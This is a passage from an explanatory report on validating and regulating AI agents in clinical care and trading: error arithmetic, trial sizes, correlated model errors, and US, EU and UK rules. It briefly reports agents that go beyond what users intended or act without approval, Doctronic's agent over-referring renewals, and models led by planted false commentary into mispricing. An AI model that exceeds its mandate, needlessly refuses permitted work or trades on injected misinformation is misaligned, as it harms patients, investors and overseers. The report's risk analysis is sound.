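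Here e is the agent's rate of serious errors, c is the catch rate, i is the share of sound drafts to which the reviewer adds a serious error, and s is the average severity of an error.

Suppose an agent drafts plans for 100,000 patients, 1% of the drafts contain a serious error, and doctors catch 65% of those errors. They would miss 350 of the 1,000 errors. The 65% is optimistic, because it is roughly the rate at which CORA's doctors kept a correct answer they already had. Across all of CORA's errors, the catch rate was 34%, which would leave 660 errors uncaught.

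The errors that reviewers introduce are easy to overlook because i is small, but it applies to 99,000 sound drafts. If i is 0.1%, reviewers add 99 errors and the total rises to 449. If i is 0.66%, they add about as many errors as they catch. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, or 0.9%. Those were exam answers, and few such mistakes would seriously harm a patient. Still, a hospital that measures only the share of errors its reviewers catch could miss a problem of similar size.

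Average severity can mislead too. Suppose the 1,000 errors consist of 900 poorly chosen antibiotics and 100 missed clots, and doctors catch 70% of the antibiotic errors and 20% of the missed clots. The overall catch rate is still 65%, but 80 missed clots get through. If doctors caught 65% of each kind, 35 would.

The same formula, without the new errors, gives the standard an agent must meet. If a hospital will accept one serious error per 10,000 patients after review, that standard depends on the catch rate as follows.

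| Catch rate | Errors left out of 1,000 | Highest acceptable error rate for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 34% | 660 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 65% | 350 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if doctors catch 65% of an agent's errors, the number of errors falls by a factor of less than three. An agent that makes a hundred times too many errors for a task will still make far too many with a doctor checking it.

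### Severity, reversibility, speed and spread

A single number for severity leaves out how quickly an error does harm, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it reaches.

| Error | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Speed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a blocked artery | Often fatal | Rarely, after the first hours | Hours | One patient |
| Ordering a needless CT scan | Usually slight | The bill, but not the radiation | Minutes | One patient, and others waiting for the scanner |
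| Overlooking the warehouse sale | A bad investment | Yes, until someone trades on it | Days or months | One fund's clients |
| Sending an order ten times too large | Possibly a large part of the fund | Only by trading back, often at a loss | Seconds | The fund, and others trading that share |
| Fifty funds selling on one misreading | Losses for many investors | Prices may recover, but people who had to sell keep their losses | Minutes | The whole market |

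Review can stop an error that takes days to do harm, but an oversized order can do harm before anyone reviews it, so the software needs to limit order size. If an agent could make errors that nobody can undo, more evidence is needed before it goes into use.

### Errors over many steps

If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming that errors are independent and never corrected. Under the same assumptions, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time for the whole task to go right 99% of the time.

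If later steps repair half of the errors, the effective error rate per step falls to 0.5% and about 90% of cases end well. Repairing nine in ten raises that share to 98%. For example, an agent that has read an outdated record can recover by asking the patient about her tablets.

The result also changes when errors share a cause. Suppose 1% of patients have such poor records that the agent gets every step wrong, while it makes no mistakes with anyone else. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but now 99% of cases go right from start to finish. If instead no case contains more than one error, 20% of cases go wrong. Without recovery, then, 99% accuracy per step is compatible with anywhere from 80% to 99% of cases succeeding.

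Clustered errors are harder to catch. If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1%, but if both rely on the same poor record, they could still miss 10%. A hospital therefore can't judge whether an agent is good enough from step accuracy alone, and needs to test it on whole cases.

### Declining to answer

An agent can also avoid errors by referring low-confidence cases to a person. Suppose it refers 5,000 of the 100,000 patients to doctors, and those 5,000 include 800 of the 1,000 cases it would have got wrong. That leaves 200 errors. If doctors catch 65% of them, 70 remain, compared with 350 without referral. The doctors will make some mistakes on the 5,000, which are probably the harder cases. They may also catch less than 65% of the other 200 errors, since the agent's confidence was high in those cases.

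How sure an agent should be before it answers depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a referral costs r and a wrong answer costs L, the agent should answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − r/L. With a $50 referral, that threshold is 90% if an error costs $500 and 99% if it costs $5,000.

An accuracy score doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. For example, two models could each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one might guess wrongly on 60% of the remaining 200 and the other on 5%. If both declined to answer the rest, about one in eight of the first model's answers would be wrong (120 of 920), compared with about one in 80 of the second's (10 of 810).

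A model that declines too readily creates work. Doctronic's agent, for example, referred some renewals that the company's doctors thought it could have approved. A buyer should therefore ask for three figures on its own cases: how often the agent declines, how often it is wrong when it answers, and how many declined cases needed a person.

### How many cases without an accident

If serious errors occur at rate p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error. If one serious error occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total, and if two occur, about 63,000.

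A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent whose true rate of serious errors is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 300,000.

A hospital with 50,000 suitable patients a year could collect the 30,000 cases in about seven months of shadow running, in which the agent works on live cases but nobody uses its output. The main expense is checking the output, which takes 5,000 hours of a doctor's time at ten minutes a case. If the checkers notice only half of the serious errors, the hospital needs twice as many cases. If the supplier changes the model halfway through, the earlier cases may no longer count.

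The result also applies only to the mix of patients in the test. If ten in every 1,000 patients with abdominal pain have a blocked artery, a test on 30,000 of these patients would include about 300 blocked arteries. Catching all 300 would show only that the agent misses fewer than about 1% of such cases. The hospital can test the agent on rare, dangerous diseases much more quickly by adding old cases, as long as it reports those results separately.

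### How many patients in a trial

Showing that patients do better takes a comparison between two groups. For a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula gives about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% (p₁ = 0.020, p₂ = 0.015). Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would need only about 2,300 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

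These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. If a trial assigns the agent to clinicians, as the one at Penda did, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The number needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and the intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between clinicians. With 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89. The trial then needs about 20,400 patients per group and about 450 clinicians in total. Agweyu and colleagues had 103 clinicians. They had planned for failures to fall by half and for a design effect of 1.5.

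Adding clinicians is more efficient than adding patients per clinician. With 45 patients per clinician, the design effect falls to 1.44 and the trial needs 15,500 patients per group, but it must recruit about 690 clinicians in total.

A hospital that wants an agent to take over a task may only need to show that the agent is no worse than a doctor. If treatment fails for 2% of patients either way, ruling out an increase of more than half a percentage point takes about 12,300 patients per group, before any design effect. A smaller trial that finds no significant difference is much weaker evidence, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading their own safety results as proof of equivalence.

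### How many years of trading

For a trading strategy, the equivalent calculation uses the Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent from year to year, the t-statistic, which measures how far the average return stands out from the noise, is about:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would be expected to reach that in (2/0.5)² = 16 years, and one with a ratio of 1 in four years. Luck could push the result either way, so the first strategy would have only about an even chance of reaching 2 after 16 years. It would need about 31 years for an 80% chance. These figures are for a single strategy that never changes. If its makers picked it from many, the deflated Sharpe ratio sets a higher bar.

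Over one year, this formula predicts a 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio about 3.9 wide, which matches the median interval for Wang's agents. A strategy with a measured ratio of 1.5 after a year could therefore have a true ratio below zero.

A fund can learn more quickly by examining individual decisions. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by how each share did against the index over the next five days. The average advantage was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, which makes a large short-term advantage unlikely. Factual errors are even easier to count. A fund can check 3,000 figures against the filings in a few weeks, and if it finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

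### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose each hospital has a 1% chance of a serious software fault in any year. Among 100 hospitals with unrelated systems, about one a year will have a fault, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model and the fault is in the model, most years will pass without a fault, but in about one year in 100 every hospital will have it at once. The average number of hospitals affected per year is the same, but when the shared model fails, none of the other hospitals can safely take the patients. Comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal the fault either, because they would all have it.

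Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first part but not the second. With 50 independent funds and σ² set to 1, the variance of their average error is 0.02. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.51, so averaging the 50 funds reduces error no more than averaging two independent ones.

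Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model and at least 0.010 for any number of models combined, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

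More capable models agreed with each other more, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, buying from several suppliers won't spread the risk much. The evidence is thin because the 21 pairs compared involve only seven models. Several suppliers may also be selling the same model under different names, a hidden dependence that the Dubai Financial Services Authority warns about.

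Agreement among models is harmless when they are right, but it can lead to large errors when the same false information misleads them all. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral commentary.

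This was an extreme test because the comments told the models to trade on the lower value, every agent in a given market ran on the same model, and no better-informed investor could trade against them. It shows that shared false information can turn a helpful group of traders into a harmful one, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real market.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

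In economics, herding means ignoring your own information to follow others. Language models seem to do this less than people. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. Each trader sees the trades made so far and a private signal about an asset's value, which is right 70% of the time. The trader then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

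In one version, the four models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another, where traders could not be sure whether the asset's value had changed, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded in either version, while the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the first and about 6% in the second.

The reason is less reassuring. After a run of mostly purchases had pushed the price to 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored what the other trades implied and valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Accounting for those trades would have given values of 96 and 83, so buying was right whatever the signal. When Hansen and Lee instructed the models on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff roughly quadrupled. An investment firm would probably give its agents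 similar instructions.

The models also shared a problem with reversed colour signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, a quarter of their decisions were plain errors, such as buying on bad news, compared with none when the colours had their usual meanings.

These results don't rule out the case where fifty funds misread the same filing. Each trader in the experiment had a separate signal to follow or ignore, but fifty funds that give the same filing to the same model have, in effect, a single signal. They can all sell at once without watching each other.

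Other simulations have had mixed results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) notes that recent reasoning models have tended to trade on an asset's underlying value, which should calm markets, but suggests this may be because those experiments included few kinds of agent. In its own experiments, models behaved very differently from one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that using different models isn't enough if the agents still interact in the same environment. No experiment has tested the theory's assumption about how agents behave in stressed markets.

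Central banks are concerned about several versions of the problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. Weistroffer's study for the European Central Bank, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), found that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Business Quarter reports the Bank of England as saying that harm can arise even when every agent works as intended.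 For example, an agent that moves a saver's money out of a weak bank may serve that saver well and still contribute to a run.

So far these are mostly warnings, because agents still have a limited role in the most important financial functions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to try to get better evidence. Its *Project Logos* (2026) places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to study what makes the agents act alike and whether they amplify price movements when the market is under stress.

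## What medical regulators require

A company has to show a regulator evidence only if its agent counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what the company intends the software to do. A model sold to diagnose rashes is usually a device, but a general chatbot built on the same model usually isn't, even if a doctor asks it about a rash. The United States makes a large exception for software whose advice a doctor can check, but the European Union does not.

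### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to fall outside device law:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
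3. It supports a health professional's decisions or offers her recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA lists this guidance as final. It is not binding, but it tells companies which products the agency means to pursue.

The condition about independent review is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the makers developed and tested the software, which patients the data came from, and what is missing from the current patient's record. It also denies the exemption to software used for critical, urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the advice and automation bias gets worse under pressure.

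An agent that lists possible causes for the woman with abdominal pain is therefore probably a device, since a blocked artery leaves only hours to act. The FDA's examples make a similar distinction. Software that recommends a care pathway for back pain can avoid device requirements if the pain is chronic, but not if it follows an injury.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed a rule so that software can recommend a single option without the agency enforcing device requirements, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). One of the FDA's examples is a single diagnosis where the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the software itself has to determine which alternatives are improbable. The agent in the abdominal pain case, for example, ranked a clot low because it treated the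 woman as still taking her blood thinner.

The exemption also depends on whether a doctor could review the advice, not on whether doctors catch its errors. CORA showed its sources, yet doctors usually gave up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. An agent could meet all four conditions and still mislead doctors in this way.

### Authorisation, and the nearest precedent

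A company whose agent counts as a medical device usually has three routes to the American market. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials.

A 510(k) submission may not need a clinical study. One example is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports her readings by voice or text, and the software uses the doctor's rule to calculate her next dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead supplied software tests and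 studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and calls the app the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. According to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

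The clearance is therefore a precedent for using a language model as the interface to a fixed calculation, but it is little guide to whether the FDA would accept a model's clinical judgement. The conversation still matters for safety, because if the model misheard a blood sugar reading of 110 as 210, the algorithm would work correctly but give the wrong dose. No LLM agent that makes its own diagnoses appears to have FDA authorisation.

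UpDoc also got advance approval for certain future changes through a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new submission to the FDA. UpDoc's plan covers new insulin products, more languages, other ways of entering data, and some new dosing features. Every update must pass all of its tests, and the same inputs must always produce the same dose. None of the plan's six categories covers replacing the language model, which would be the most important change for a diagnostic agent.

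### Stricter rules or lighter ones

The AMA wants risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. It also wants clinical AI tools to have auditable safety and efficacy data and to be covered by rules on liability and documentation, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces another new policy, that an AI cannot be licensed as a physician. This policy is hard to reconcile with the licence that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed.

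Critics of the FDA think it already regulates too much. According to Covington, some, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support added conditions that Congress had never written. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that FDA policy could keep decision-support tools out of electronic patient records, where they could combine information from many sources. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many companies are waiting for the FDA to clarify what it needs because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

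AEI's point about records is a good one, because a doctor who has to retype a case into a separate chatbot will leave things out. Light rules make sense for advice on a long-term condition, when the doctor has days to check it, but they are harder to defend in an emergency. An exemption for advice also gives companies a reason to describe a diagnostic agent as an adviser, even if busy doctors will in practice sign whatever it proposes.

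### State law

American states decide who may practise medicine, and their licensing laws assume that the practitioner is a person. Utah waived some of its rules for Doctronic's pilot, but a state can waive only its own rules. If the pilot reaches its final phase, no professional will review most prescription renewals before they take effect, so Doctronic would find it hard to claim the federal exemption for advice that a professional can review.

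Other states have added restrictions. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. California requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Dropping the label after review may give patients too much confidence, because doctors missed many faulty drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) calls the present rules a patchwork. Most of them apply to AI in every sector and don't mention health care.

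### The European Union

EU device law has no equivalent of the American exemption. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, even if a doctor can check all of its output. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software drives the decision, so an agent that only informs an emergency doctor may be in a lower class than one that makes the diagnosis.

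For devices in class IIa or higher, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body before the product can carry the CE mark. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess devices. The maker must evaluate clinical evidence for the device's stated purpose, keep collecting evidence once it is on sale, and get the notified body's approval for significant changes.

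A medical device that needs a notified body's assessment and relies on AI also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act adds several duties:

- **Risk management:** the maker identifies and reduces risks throughout the product's life.
- **Data:** training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting where the system will be used.
- **Logging:** the system automatically records events, so that people can trace what it did.
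- **Human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act specifically requires makers to help them stay aware of automation bias.

Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic agents. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the simplification package that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved the date to August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that most of these duties should apply to medical devices only through later rules under device law. For now, a European hospital that buys a diagnostic agent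 has to rely mainly on device law, and should write the logging and oversight it wants into the contract.

Prof. Valmed, the tool from the rheumatology trial, has had a CE mark since March 2025. The mark means that its maker met the requirements for selling it to support doctors' decisions. It doesn't mean that doctors diagnose more accurately with the tool, and in the trial they didn't. MedPage Today reports that the tool alone named the right disease first in a third of cases, which was no better than the doctors who used it. The trial was too small to show that the certification was a mistake, but a hospital that wants better diagnoses needs evidence that the tool improves them, which a CE mark doesn't provide.

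### The United Kingdom

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), treats a language model as a medical device if its developer builds, adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose. A general-purpose model without such claims is unlikely to count. British classification rules still derive from older European ones, which put much diagnostic software in class I. The maker of a class I product declares that the product meets the rules, and no outside body checks the evidence first. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes.

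NHS safety standards partly fill this gap. They require both the supplier of a health IT system and the organisation that installs it to prepare a safety case, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The hospital's safety case can cover matters the supplier can't know, such as how many drafts each doctor will have to review.

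The MHRA has been using a programme called the AI Airlock to test how AI products fit the rules. In September 2025, it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. The commission asked for evidence on how to keep patients safe as products change after approval, and on how to divide responsibility among makers, hospitals and clinicians.

### Who answers for wrong advice

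Courts decide who compensates an injured patient, separately from the regulators who decide what a company may sell. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes AI as arriving faster than malpractice law can adapt, so the outcomes below are based on general legal principles rather than settled case law.

If the doctor signs the agent's plan and the woman's clot goes untreated, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. The agent's recommendation is unlikely to be a sufficient defence, particularly if the product is exempt, because the exemption assumes that the doctor doesn't rely primarily on its advice. The hospital may also be liable, either as the doctor's employer or because it chose, installed or monitored the agent carelessly.

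If she overrides the agent's wrong advice and treats the clot, the patient has no injury to sue over. If she rejects the wrong advice but makes a different mistake, she is responsible for it. If she overrides correct advice, she is usually protected at present as long as she followed ordinary practice. But as more doctors use these tools, using them may become part of ordinary practice, and ignoring a correct warning could then count as negligence. Because a doctor could eventually face claims both for following the agent and for ignoring it, she has a reason to record why she made each decision.

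Suing the company is harder in the United States, where courts have not settled when software is a product under liability law. FDA premarket approval also blocks many patients' claims under state law, though 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. The EU is making product liability claims easier with a new directive that explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove.

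The AMA has called for clear accountability in clinical AI. Accountability matters most when an agent acts alone, because no doctor has signed the decision. Before a hospital switches on such an agent, it should settle by contract who pays if the agent's decision harms a patient.

### The rules at each level of autonomy

No regulator uses the four autonomy levels as legal categories, but the rules apply to them roughly as follows.

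| Autonomy level | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Exempt if a clinician can check the basis and has time to do so; otherwise a device | A device, normally class IIa or higher |
| Draft for approval | The same test, but a ready-made order is harder to present as one option among several | A device, in a class that depends on the harm a wrong decision could do |
| Act within limits | A device; UpDoc is the nearest precedent | A device, probably in a higher class than one that only informs |
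| Act alone | A device, probably needing De Novo or premarket approval; state licensing law is a further obstacle | Probably class III if an error could kill; the AI Act will also require effective human oversight |

American and EU rules differ most for agents that give advice. An American company may be able to sell an agent that advises on chronic back pain without submitting anything to the FDA, while in the EU a notified body would have to examine it. An American hospital that buys an exempt agent therefore has to do more of the validation itself.

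### Rules for a fixed function, and the FDA's reply

Device law classifies a product by what it does, and what an agent does can change from case to case. In the abdominal pain example, the agent read the written report of an ultrasound, which is ordinary medical information. If it had opened the scan and measured something, it would have been processing a medical image and would have lost the exemption. A developer who wants to stay exempt has to withhold the image tool, because the agent can't be relied on not to use it.

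The FDA set out its thinking on such problems in August 2026, in a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

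The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection rates lower than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain rates high, although it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The FDA would judge a long conversation by where it might realistically lead.

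Nobody can test every path an agent might take, but the FDA points out that nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient either. Its proposal borrows from Bergman and colleagues' licensing idea but stays within device law. A company would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on up to ten kinds of competence. These include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure. An agent would also have to detect when a tool returns an error, and stop and involve a person before taking an irreversible step.

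Tests in more realistic conditions would follow. Innolitics lists five kinds, from least to most rigorous: past cases, shadow running, consultations with actors, clinicians' assessments of real cases, and a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. Not every product would need the last. The lead that AMIE's plans had with actors did not carry over to real patients, which suggests caution about skipping the later tests. The FDA also suggests comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice", though such a comparison can hide where the errors occur.

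Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, how the levels match the existing device classes, or which generative products count as devices. The FDA's discussion paper also proposes no separate framework for agents. Formal guidance could be years away. The FDA approved its earliest advance change plans in 2020, well before Congress authorised them, so its decisions on individual devices may again set the rules before guidance does.

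Most agents run on another company's model, which that company can change at any time. The FDA holds that the maker of the medical product remains responsible for it. The maker might have to repeat the original tests after each update. The model's developer could also voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model's training, weaknesses and planned updates. A hospital needs a contract that guarantees it notice of any change and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

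The most consequential proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get products through the FDA, strongly favours this because a study before launch covers only one version and a limited group of patients. The argument has some merit, since even a large study can miss rare dangers.

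However, monitoring has the same weakness if it relies on small random samples. Suppose an agent sees 50,000 patients a year and seriously harms one in 1,000, and clinicians review a random 1% of its cases. The 500 reviewed cases would have about a 60% chance of including none of the 50 harmed patients. A company that wants to launch with less evidence should therefore also have to follow up the patients most likely to reveal an error, such as everyone who goes into hospital within a week of seeing the agent.

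## What financial regulators require

Financial regulators authorise firms, set rules for activities such as advising clients or placing orders, and then check how firms behave. A company must satisfy a regulator about a diagnostic agent before selling it as a medical device, but most financial software needs no such approval. A fund can therefore start using a trading agent without showing any regulator that the agent's trades are likely to make money.

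The firm keeps the evidence. Supervisors can ask to see it, but often do so only after the agent is in use, and the public rarely sees it. Anyone can read the FDA's summary of the tests behind UpDoc's insulin app, but a client who wants similar information about a fund's trading agent has to get it from the fund.

### British rules on activities and managers

The FCA does not intend to write rules specific to AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). It applies its existing rules instead, and in November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page on how those rules affect agents. Albu reports that a company may need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, promotes financial products, arranges credit or gives financial advice. This applies even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Stan (2026) adds in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders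 they may need a licence* that the FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later.

Advice is the hardest of these activities to identify. Suppose a saver owns shares in the manufacturer that sold its warehouse. An app that summarises the annual report for her is giving information. If it also has data showing that she retires next year and has most of her savings in those shares, and it tells her to sell, it is probably giving financial advice. A chatbot can move from information to advice within a conversation, even if nobody at the company that runs it decided to offer advice.

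An authorised firm remains responsible for an agent it uses, even if another company built it. The FCA expects the firm to understand how much autonomy the agent has, what could go wrong, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. If the agent affects retail customers, the Consumer Duty also requires the firm to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank needs to know whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed that agent to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

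The FCA has also begun to publish examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from live tests with firms, in *AI in financial services* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

Regulators hold individuals accountable as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each important part of a firm's business has a named senior manager. The FCA can penalise that manager if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, *The Mills Review* found this regime robust when an agent's user is its operator, collaborator or consultant, but saw growing opacity as people delegate more. On the four autonomy levels, the regime works well for agents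 that advise, and starts to work less well at about the point where a person only approves what the agent has drafted.

Mills leaves open what "reasonable steps" would mean for a manager in that position. She might test the agent, cap its trades and have someone read its logs, but no official standard specifies how much of this is enough.

The review is less useful on professional trading because wholesale markets were outside its scope, as JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes. The FCA is studying those markets separately. It also planned to review which activities need authorisation, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. That review was planned for within three to six months of the July report, which would mean by January 2027.

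### American bank guidance that leaves agents out

In 2011, American bank supervisors published guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. They expected people independent of a model's developers to examine its design, compare its output with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance.

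The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps many of the same ideas. Banks would generally validate a model, including one bought from a supplier, before first using it, and would consider what happens when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional formula that scores loan applications, but not an agent that reads the applicant's file and recommends a decision.

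Agents are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. The same footnote tells banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

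Less than seven months later, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", following an executive order that uses the term for what most people call AI. It suggests that controls should depend more on the consequences of failure and how much a bank has delegated than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

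According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is a useful test, which Knight Capital's staff would have failed. However, the framework creates no new requirements and covers only banks that the OCC supervises, which excludes hedge funds.

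### Brokers, advisers and their clients

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has taken a different approach from the banking agencies. In a 2024 notice, it reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it raised concerns that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct a decision. It suggested that brokers restrict what agents can reach, log what they do and decide where a person must step in. Brokers don't have to follow these suggestions, but they must follow the older rules on supervision and record-keeping.

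One older FINRA rule does not fit agents well. It requires the people at a broker who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy to pass an exam and register. If an agent devises a strategy on its own, the responsible person is presumably whoever set up the agent, though that person may never have seen the strategy.
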